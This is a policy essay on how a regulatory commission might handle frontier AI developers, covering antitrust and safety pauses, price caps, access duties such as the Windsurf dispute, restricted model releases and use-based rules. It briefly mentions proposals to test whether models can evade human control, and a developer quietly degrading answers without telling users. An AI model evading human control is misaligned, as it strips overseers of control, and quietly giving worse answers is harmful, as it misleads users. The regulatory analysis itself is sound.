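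Sacks is right that any developer could slow down tomorrow. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports the usual reply, that a company slowing down alone would lose out to its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn 5 units if both race. If both slow down, each earns 8, because they spend less on computers and face less pressure to cut prices. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and its rival earns 10. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so without a binding agreement both race and earn 5.

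The railroads' pools collapsed for the same reason. A safety slowdown differs from a pool in its effect on everyone else. Suppose customers lose 10 units of benefit because the slowdown delays better models. People outside the two companies gain overall only if the slowdown reduces the expected harm from AI by more than 10 units. They are 20 better off if it prevents 30 units of harm, but 8 worse off if it prevents only 2, in which case the agreement has worked like a cartel. The developers earn 8 each in both cases, so we can't tell from their profits which kind of agreement it is.

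We could learn more from the terms of the agreement. Felstead (2025) notes that cooperation on safety could raise antitrust concerns, including limits on output, the division of markets and the sharing of information. A pause in training more capable models limits output in a sense, but it has a plausible safety purpose, unlike an agreement about prices or about who serves which customers. Developers can also share the results of safety tests without sharing their product plans. A limit on only the most capable models would restrain the leader first, while one that froze every company in its current position would protect the leader from rivals who were catching up.

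Antitrust law is unsettled enough to discourage even a sincere agreement to pause AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that it might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has suggested. An article in Lawfare proposes safe harbors that would protect responsible cooperation on safety from antitrust liability.

Congress could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, but government involvement does not guarantee that an agreement serves the public, as the railroads' rate bureaus showed. Monitoring can also help a cartel, as published tariffs could help the railroads. Each developer would learn from inspections of training runs whether its rivals were keeping to the agreed pace.

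A commission of lawyers could check whether the developers had discussed prices, divided up customers or shut out newcomers, but it would need someone who could test the models to find out whether the extra time had made them safer.

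## Controlling prices

The five lawyers on the imaginary commission could check invoices to see whether a developer had charged the legal price, but somebody would first have to set that price. Economists have proposed several ways to set it, and some require much more knowledge from the regulator than others.

### Paying the company its costs

American regulators have usually priced electricity through cost-of-service regulation. The regulator works out what it costs a company to provide the service and lets it collect that much from customers:

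allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × invested capital)

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years of its use, and the allowed return pays the people who financed it. An article in American Affairs calls the method "one big division problem," because the price is the total cost divided by the amount sold. Suppose a frontier developer has operating costs of $6 billion, depreciation of $2 billion, taxes of $500 million and $15 billion of invested capital, on which the commission allows a 10 percent return. The return is $1.5 billion, so the developer may collect $10 billion in total. Developers bill by the token, a small piece of text. If this one sells 2,000 trillion tokens, the price is $5 per million.

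An accountant could check most of the operating costs and taxes, but depreciation would be harder. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. The typical frontier model lost 96 percent of its share of revenue in a year, and AI developers stopped serving models after about 16 months. But companies write off the servers that run these models over five or six years.

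Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. If the commission recovers this cost from customers over five years, they pay $200 million a year, and about $733 million is still unpaid when the developer retires the model after 16 months. Either customers go on paying for a model they can't use, or investors lose the money. If the commission spreads the cost over 16 months instead, customers pay $750 million in the first year.

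The developer would have a good argument for the faster schedule, but its customers would also have a good argument for a slower one. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so a model still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before, despite its smaller share. Zhang and colleagues also separate spending on a single model from spending on know-how, which keeps its value longer because the developer can use it in later models. No developer discloses how much it spends on each. The commission could order developers to disclose this, but it would need someone who understands training to tell whether they had divided the costs honestly.

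A company will also use too much capital if its allowed return is higher than what the capital costs it, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962. Suppose investors require 8 percent and the commission allows 10 percent. Then $10 billion of needless data centers brings in $1 billion a year and costs $800 million to finance, so the company keeps an extra $200 million. Customers pay the whole $1 billion, plus depreciation. *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026) similarly describes American electric utilities as a "spend more, make more" business.

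The commission could remove the temptation by allowing a return of exactly 8 percent, but it would have to know what investors require, and if it guessed 7 percent the company would build too little. The allowed return is contentious even for electricity, an old and familiar business. *Some states blast utilities for 'blatant corporate greed' as profits rise* (Levy, 2026) reports that states attacked utilities' profits as electric bills went up.

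The commission could also refuse to pay for data centers that the developer didn't need, but it would have to forecast demand and judge how much computing the next model would take to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a needless $10 billion might not stand out. Anyone who wants AI development to slow down has particular reason to be wary of this way of controlling prices, since it would pay developers to buy more computing power.

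### Capping the price

A price cap requires less knowledge of costs. The regulator chooses a starting price and then adjusts it every year by a formula:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the yearly efficiency gain the regulator expects. With a price of $10, inflation of 3 percent and an X of 5 percent, next year's cap is $10 × 0.98 = $9.80. Britain used this kind of formula for British Telecom after privatizing it in 1984. The company keeps whatever it saves, so a needless data center costs it money instead of earning a return.

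The commission could look up inflation, but it would still have to choose X. Suppose the service costs the company $9 to provide. If that cost falls by 20 percent, to $7.20, the company's margin grows from $1 to $2.60 in a year. If it stays at $9, the cap falls below that cost in the sixth year. Regulators therefore review X every few years, and before each review the company has a reason to make its costs look high.

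A developer could get around the cap by quietly supplying a weaker model, or by selling a model that uses more tokens. If the $9.80 buys a million tokens, a task that takes 100,000 tokens costs 98 cents. If a new version reasons at greater length and uses 200,000 tokens on the same task, the customer pays $1.96 at the same price per token. To prevent this, the commission would have to cap the price of a finished task, which would require someone to define the task and test whether the model had done it well.

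### Comparing companies

A regulator can rely less on what a company says about its own costs by looking at similar companies, a method the economist Andrei Shleifer analyzed in 1985 as yardstick competition. Suppose three developers provide the same service at costs of $6, $8 and $10, and the regulator sets each one's price at the average cost of the other two. The first may charge $9, the second $8 and the third $7. No developer can raise its own price by exaggerating its costs, and each keeps what it saves by reducing them. The third loses $3 on every sale until it becomes more efficient.

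The method fails if the companies agree to exaggerate their costs, which is easier when there are only a few of them, or if their costs differ for good reasons. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be a better yardstick. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect competition to keep the price of running such a model fairly close to the cost of the computers. The commission could compare a developer's price with the price of an open model of similar ability without seeing anyone's books. It would have to add an allowance for training, which companies that only run an open model don't pay for, and it would need a tester to judge whether the two models were similar.

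### What hidden costs force a regulator to concede

In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best a regulator can do when only the company knows its costs. A simplified example shows why the regulator has to concede something.

Suppose each unit of service costs either $4 or $6 to provide, with equal probability, and customers buy (12 − p) million units at a price of p dollars. If the commission knew the cost, it would set the price at that level. But a company with a cost of $4 can claim that its cost is $6, sell 6 million units at that price, and make a profit of $2 on each, or $12 million in total. To get the company to report its true cost, the commission must therefore pay it $12 million on top of a $4 price.

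The commission can make the lie less profitable. It announces that a company claiming a cost of $6 must charge $8, a price at which it will sell only 4 million units, and must hand over the extra $8 million for the commission to return to customers. A company with a cost of $4 would now gain only $2 × 4 million = $8 million by lying, so the commission can pay it $8 million instead of $12 million to tell the truth. Counting these payments, customers gain $20 million on average, compared with $19 million under the simpler rule.

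The commission's ignorance still hurts the public in two ways. A company with low costs keeps $8 million that a fully informed regulator would not have given it. If costs are high, customers buy less than they should because the price is above cost. Even this rule requires the commission to know how likely each cost is and how much customers would buy at each price. Because AI costs and demand change quickly, the commission would probably have to allow for a much wider range, which usually means conceding more to the company.

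### Whether a cap on AI prices would bind

A price cap has no effect if prices fall faster than the cap does. The price of AI has fallen very fast, though the size of the drop depends on how it is measured. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and a cheap Google model in early 2025. That comparison understates the change, because the later model was also far more capable.

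*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how prices changed with capability held constant, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year. Almost all of this decline came from new models that did more for a similar price, while the prices of existing models fell by only 7 percent a year. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern but a faster fall.

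Gundlach and colleagues looked at the cheapest ways to reach a given test score rather than an average over the whole market. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is based on the cost of completing tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Fall per year | What $10 becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, existing models' own prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | $9.30 |
| Zhu, constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | $6.00 |
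| Zhang and colleagues, constant capability | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | $2.90 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, same test score | 2024 to 2025 | 80% to 90% | $1 to $2 |
| Epoch AI, completed tasks | since 2023 | 92% | $0.77 |

All of these are below the $9.80 cap, so on average the cap would have made no difference, though it could have mattered in particular cases. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the developers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their low launch prices once customers had adopted them. A cap on each model's own price would have limited those increases, and the lawyers could have enforced it using only a price list. But developers might have responded by launching at higher prices.

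To make the cap bind in more cases, the commission would need a much larger X. With an X of 40 percent, a $10 price would have to fall to $6.30 in a year. If progress stalled, as it seems to have done in Zhu's index in early 2026, the developer might have to sell at a loss. The commission would have to guess how fast the whole technology will improve, whereas British Telecom's regulator had to guess at efficiency gains of a few percentage points.

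The commission would also have to decide how much better each new model was than the last, which is a technical question. Zhu tested how much the answer depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into the models' training data. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one common statistical method it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from about 53 percent to about 30 percent. Developers had themselves reported 40 percent of the scores on the ten benchmarks that anchor the quality scale. If such a scale determined what they could charge, they would have a strong reason to report favorable scores and withhold the others.

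Falling prices don't necessarily lower bills. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had too little data on tasks to contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Governments usually control a company's prices because competition won't keep them down. A natural monopoly is a business in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026) describes the bargain behind electricity regulation, in which the government gives a company its own territory and the company serves everyone there at regulated prices.

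Some people would extend this tradition to AI. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the most general models to electric infrastructure. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, recalls that states and Congress regulated railroad prices when railroads carried 90 percent of the country's coal. But he thinks the problem is more urgent in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the market.

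Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, rests the case on more than natural monopoly. He writes that public utilities tend to be services that many other businesses depend on and in which something weakens competition, such as natural monopoly, the cost of switching suppliers, or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. He and the legal scholar Tejas Narechania had earlier argued that AI has the structure of a natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Users' data might then improve the leading model and attract still more users.

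In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that a high fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Rivals can also catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and within two years the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model for just over $5 million, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes DeepSeek's research costs. They think users' data now matters little, because developers improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. Customers also prefer different models for different purposes.

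Training has become much more expensive since then, but so far the evidence on competition mostly supports them. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks, and that newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. A natural monopolist would not lose customers so quickly. But people use OpenRouter largely because it makes switching easy. A hospital that has spent a year building its records system around one model can't switch so easily, and the developer may be able to overcharge it. Sitaraman's argument about switching costs would still apply to that hospital even if Goldstein and Salib are right about natural monopoly.

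Goldstein and Salib also argue that utility regulation would be harmful even if AI were a natural monopoly. Nobody can predict which approach to AI will work best, so they want many companies to try different ones, and they think some temporary monopoly profit is a useful reward for the companies that succeed. This is a stronger argument against a protected monopoly with government-approved investments than against a limit on price increases for existing customers.

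The ICC's costly protection of trucking companies is another reason to avoid the full bargain. Sitaraman lists "preventing destructive competition" among the traditional goals of utility law, and a developer losing customers every 12 weeks would probably welcome it. Even a maximum price can help a large developer if smaller rivals cannot cover their costs at that price.

### Harms that price rules can and cannot reach

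Price rules can keep a service affordable and protect customers who would find it hard to leave. They do much less for people who never buy the service, such as the victims of a biological weapon designed with a model's help. Jacobin's article opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, a danger that a price cap would not have reduced. Goldstein and Salib want governments to regulate such risks, but argue that tools designed for monopolies are the wrong ones.

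A price rule can also affect how much a developer spends on safety. Under a price cap, the developer keeps any money it saves on testing as profit, so it has a reason to test less. Cost-of-service regulation could let the developer recover the cost of testing from customers, but the regulator would then have to judge whether the tests were worth paying for.

Lower prices can increase harm. Suppose a million tokens of fraudulent messages bring a criminal $9.90 on average. The fraud loses money if those tokens cost $10, but becomes profitable if the cap lowers the price to $9.80. This applies mostly to abuse that depends on cheap, high-volume use, since a 20-cent difference wouldn't matter to a terrorist willing to pay thousands of dollars for help with a weapon.

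To discourage the fraud, the government would have to raise the price instead, with either a minimum price or a tax. Both would also burden honest customers. Developers would keep the extra money from a minimum price, so they would have a reason to lobby for a higher one. The money from a tax would go to the government.

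## Controlling who gets access and on what terms

A price cap does not help a customer whom the developer refuses to serve, but a common carrier's duty to serve all comers would. However, some AI models can do things that a developer perhaps should not sell to everyone. Congress could ask the five lawyers on the imaginary commission to enforce both a duty to serve and a duty to restrict access.

### The duty to serve

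*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says English courts have applied a duty of this kind to inns since at least the fourteenth century. Americans extended it to each new means of communication. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, says that in 1846 the bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company required it to send messages in the order they arrived, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station," with exceptions such as government messages in an emergency. A clerk could follow that rule without knowing how a telegraph worked. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in the Carterfone case that AT&T could not discriminate against other companies' equipment on its telephone network. Ramzanali credits that decision with making way for the answering machine, the fax machine and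 the modem.

Application companies buy access to a developer's model and build products on it, such as coding assistants or tools for lawyers. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 percent of what businesses spent on this access, according to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. All three also sell their own applications, so they compete with some of their customers.

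Ramzanali and Rajan would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated" customers. Their sample statute covers prices, speed, reliability, limits on the number of requests and access to new versions. A developer could not favor companies it owns or has invested in, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an application company's private business information to compete with it. It would have to publish its prices, discounts and policies on refusing service. It could still sell faster service at a higher price if comparable customers could buy it on the same terms.

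Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make much the same proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They note that the EU's Digital Markets Act bans discrimination by large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

The sample statute leaves Congress to choose who enforces it. It sets no minimum size for coverage, and it defines a model so broadly that a small company selling software to forecast restaurant bookings would probably have to comply.

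### The Windsurf case

Both proposals rely on what happened in 2025 to Windsurf, which sells a coding assistant. Its customers could choose among many models, and the default was based on Anthropic's Claude. By April, Windsurf had annualized revenue of about $100 million and was discussing a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that they had agreed. Anthropic had launched its own coding product, Claude Code, in February.

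When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that spring, Windsurf did not get direct access, although its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to (The American Bazaar, 2025). Around the start of June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models. Windsurf insisted in its reply, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had always been willing to pay. It bought what capacity it could from other companies that run Claude, removed direct access for free and trial users, and temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini by a quarter, but some customers still left for competitors.

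An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships." Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. Two days after the press reported Cognition's purchase, Windsurf's paying customers got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

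This sequence fits Kaplan's explanation fairly well. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had little reason to supply a company now owned by the maker of another coding assistant. But Anthropic may simply have had more computing power by July. Ramzanali and Wheeler overstate slightly when they write that Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude, because Windsurf's customers could still buy their own access from Anthropic and use it inside Windsurf.

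### How a commission would decide the complaint

If the sample statute had been in force and Windsurf had complained to the five lawyers, they would first have needed proof that Anthropic had treated Windsurf differently. The withdrawal notice, the contracts and a list of the companies that had Claude 4 on launch day would probably have been enough. Slower service would be harder to prove than a withdrawal, but a customer could send the same requests from two accounts and time the answers.

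The lawyers would then have to decide whether Windsurf and Cursor were "similarly situated," a phrase the sample statute does not define. Both sold coding assistants and both would pay, but OpenAI was apparently about to buy Windsurf. The Supreme Court weakened similar wording in the short-haul rule of 1887 by letting railroads count competition as a difference in circumstances. Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic could not have curtailed Windsurf's access under their rule, but a court might well disagree. Congress could settle the matter without technical expertise by stating whether a customer's owner counts as a relevant difference.

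Some reasonable arguments support Anthropic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* observes that AI developers commonly refuse to let each other use their models. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked developers at the AI company xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. OpenAI might also have collected Claude's answers through Windsurf and used them to improve its own models. To judge that risk, the commission would need someone who knows how much one model can learn from another's answers.

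### Capacity and safety as excuses

Even if the two customers were similar, Anthropic could argue that it lacked the capacity to serve both. Its shortage seems to have been real, at least by 2026. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen about eightyfold.

But a shortage does not explain why one customer has to be cut off. Suppose ten application companies each want 12 units of computing power and the developer has 100. If it shares the shortage equally, each company gets 10. If it cuts one company off, the other nine get about 11 each. The lawyers could accept the developer's word that it has only 100 units and still ask why it cut one company off.

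The developer might answer that the companies are not equivalent, because one of them sends longer requests or needs a scarcer kind of chip. The lawyers could not test that answer. Congress could avoid the question with a simple rule for shortages, such as equal percentage cuts for everyone, though a hospital would then lose the same share of its access as a video game company.

Kaplan had made the commission's work easy by giving his main reason in public. A more careful executive would have mentioned only capacity.

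Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude rival AI assistants, then offered to let them in for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access until the Commission's antitrust investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, and could face fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected both Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion and its claim that paid access was good enough.

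The Commission has antitrust specialists who can examine such arguments, but the five lawyers could copy its remedy because it didn't require calculating a fair fee. The Commission simply ordered Meta to restore its earlier terms. Such an order would have to come quickly to help a company like Windsurf, whose troubles lasted about six weeks, and the Commission's order came the year after it started looking into Meta's terms.

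It can be harder to tell when safety is just an excuse. AT&T had long argued that other companies' devices might damage the telephone network. After it lost the Carterfone case, it made customers rent a protective device from the telephone company until the FCC adopted its own technical standards for equipment in the 1970s. The sample AI statute would let developers act to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity," but it does not require the action to be necessary or name anyone to check.

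A developer can also restrict customers without their noticing. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with hidden controls that made it less useful for some work on developing frontier AI, such as designing specialized chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the controls affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and that Anthropic did not tell users when their requests were affected. There is a safety argument for slowing such work, but many customers who ask for this help are probably building models that could compete with Anthropic's. They are unlikely to complain about a slightly worse answer if they don't know the model could have given a better one.

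Anthropic appears to have become more open about this since then. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article written by ChatGPT-6, reports that Fable 5.2 sends a narrow category of requests to an older model and that Anthropic described this as visible to users.

### What the Telecommunications Act of 1996 achieved

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, argues that regulators should focus on how a technology's owners behave rather than try to define the technology itself. His example in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) is the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Before then, telephone, broadcasting and cable companies had separate rules. Once all of them could carry digital information, a cable company could carry phone calls and the old categories made little sense. Congress let companies enter each other's markets and told the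 FCC to deal with the chokepoints that established companies controlled, without trying to predict which technology would win.

Wheeler would begin AI oversight in the same way, by requiring fair access to computing power and models, and then add safety evaluation, audits and consumer protection. Access rules appeal to a commission of lawyers because a ban on favoring a company's own products will not become outdated when engineers find a new way to train models.

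Wheeler concludes that "scale won" and does not claim that the Act worked as Congress had hoped. Much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken up in the 1980s, came back together, and a couple of national companies absorbed the local cable operators.

The Act's best-known access rule made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. This duty meant little without a price, so the FCC told state regulators to work out what each part would cost in an efficient modern network, which was a highly technical task. By the end of 2004 the newcomers had nearly a fifth of local phone lines, many of them on leased equipment. The local companies fought the rules in court for years. They lost in the Supreme Court in 2002 over how to calculate the price, but in 2004 an appeals court struck down much of the list of parts they had to lease. The FCC then phased out the kind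 of leasing that newcomers used most. AT&T and MCI, which had both relied on it, soon sold themselves to local telephone companies. As in 1897, the regulated companies weakened the rule mainly through the courts.

A neutrality rule for AI would partly avoid the problem of price, because the commission could compare what two customers pay without knowing what either should pay. But equal prices can still hurt a rival. Suppose a developer spends $2 a month running its model for each user of a coding assistant and charges every assistant, including its own, $10. Each assistant has $3 of other costs and sells for $11. An independent company loses $2 on each user and goes out of business. The developer's own assistant also loses $2 on paper, but the developer earns $8 from the model, so it makes $6 overall. To detect this, the commission would have to know the developer's costs, which are as hard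 to check here as under a price cap.

Wheeler wants an independent agency "with technical capacity," so he is not proposing to leave AI to the five lawyers. He also argues that open access has to come first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This seems to conflate access for inspectors with access for competitors and customers. A government could give inspectors access without giving it to competitors, and a paying customer does not learn how the developer trained the model.

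### The duty to withhold

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organizations a preview of a model called Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). It had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later.

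That public version was Fable 5. As Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first gave access only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By November, companies doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the restricted version of a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

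If Congress made this kind of split a legal duty, the lawyers could check who owns an applicant and whether it really does the research it describes. But somebody who understands the model would have to decide which abilities to restrict.

Adjusting the safeguards takes the same knowledge. Suppose they interrupt 40,000 sessions a week, and a looser setting would stop interrupting 30,000 harmless ones but also let 20 dangerous ones through. The looser setting is better if those 20 users could get only textbook information from the model, but not if one of them could use it to shut down a power grid. In a notice on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic announces a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Outsiders would have to test the change to tell whether it had also weakened the protection.

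### When the two duties conflict

Suppose a small security company applies for the unrestricted model. The developer turns it down but approves a larger company in which it has invested. The small company calls this discrimination. The developer replies that the small company is careless with its passwords, so criminals could get access to the model and use it to break into hospitals. The refusal may be illegal if the developer has a duty to serve customers, or required if it has a duty to withhold access.

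The lawyers could compare the two applications to see whether the developer had used the same criteria for both, but they could not tell whether the criteria were necessary, because that depends on what the model can do. If a free model that anyone can download finds the same security flaws, the refusal protects nobody. If no other model can find them nearly as well, even a strict policy may be too lenient.

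Ramzanali testified in favor of a neutrality rule, but also called for government agencies to test models before release because of the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and other weapons. So even a leading advocate of the duty to serve does not treat it as a substitute for technical knowledge.

A commission that relied on complaints would also hear mostly from companies that had lost access. Those companies have a strong reason to complain, and can bring their own engineers to argue that the developer was wrong. When a developer approves a dangerous customer, there may be no complaint until someone gets hurt.

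### Which companies would gain

Application companies would gain most from a duty to serve, but large rivals could gain too. Meta complained that the European order let OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid service for free. The leading developers would lose, so they would have reason to push for corrosive capture, probably by stretching the meaning of "similarly situated" and the scope of the security exception.

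Established application companies might also use the rule against newcomers. The sample statute treats discounts and free trials as part of what a customer pays, so a large customer could object when a developer gives free credits to startups. And published prices would help the biggest developers notice when one of them undercuts the others, as printed tariffs did for the railroads.

A duty to withhold would make a place on the approved list valuable. If 150 security companies can use the best model for finding flaws and 1,000 cannot, those 150 will win customers from the rest and have a reason to argue that admitting more companies would be dangerous. Sometimes they will be right, so the commission could not ignore them.

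Developers that keep their models on their own servers would also gain an advantage over those that release open-weight models, since nobody can withhold a model that customers have already downloaded. Ramzanali told the Senate that testing requirements should not lead to a ban on open-weight models, and he cited letters from more than 150 startups and several large companies making similar points.

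An agency that kept the approved list would control entry, the kind of power that made the Interstate Commerce Commission worth capturing. Congress could make capture less tempting by requiring the agency to approve everyone who meets published criteria and by giving approved companies no right to object to other applicants. People who understand the models would still have to write the criteria, and many of them would have worked for the developers.

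## Regulating uses instead of models

Congress could regulate what customers do with AI and leave developers mostly alone, which might let it do without people who understand the models. A bank that used a model to turn down loan applicants would answer to bank regulators, and a hospital that used the same model to diagnose patients would answer to health regulators.

### The case for use rules

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* makes the argument with fraud. (a16z is the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI startups.) A government that wants less fraud can prosecute the people who commit it, or it can make everyone who builds a useful tool assess whether a fraudster might one day use it. "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target," the firm writes. It adds that startups can afford audits and assessments less easily than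 their larger rivals can.

People who know a setting can also notice failures that a developer missed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospital staff could see that the tool was missing patients without knowing this, but someone had to examine its inputs to find out why.

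The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules. It favored industry-led standards and "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise."

These bodies know their fields, but many of their rules assume that a human does the job. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* points out that pilots need medical certificates and that cars must have foot-operated brakes. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. Regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020. The center would rather have agencies regulate performance, for example by requiring that a car can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. Agencies would need engineers to test whether software meets such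 a standard, which they don't need to check for a brake pedal.

Regulating uses would make capture harder in one way, because a developer that sells to hospitals, banks and airlines would have to influence several agencies instead of one. But each agency also has to resist the industry it regulates, and the bank regulators Kwak described knew their industry very well. People who already do a job may also use such rules to keep AI out of it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives bans on legal advice from AI as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

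### What the advocates concede

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for more than regulating uses. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes making models behave as intended but centers on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

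In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this to biological weapons. An attacker with a model's instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. The five lawyers on the imaginary commission could require every DNA supplier to screen its orders without knowing anything about AI, though biologists would have to say which sequences are dangerous. Restricting model releases, by contrast, relies on a single point of control, and Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

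They still support some rules for developers, including transparency requirements, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they want more technical expertise in government. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government has not done well.

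Other advocates make similar concessions. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* begins with "Punish harmful uses of AI," but also suggests that a technical federal office test whether models can help with weapons or evade human control. The White House asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. So these advocates agree that the government needs some knowledge of how models work internally. They disagree with supporters of stricter model rules mainly about how the government should use that knowledge, especially whether it should be able to block a release.

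### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The European Union set out to regulate AI by use. The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the examples of a spam filter, which would face no rules, and a customer-support chatbot, which would have to meet transparency requirements. High-risk systems would need a formal assessment, and the most dangerous uses would be illegal.

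The final Act kept this structure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Its examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. A lawyer could often place a product in one of these categories by asking what its maker markets it to do.

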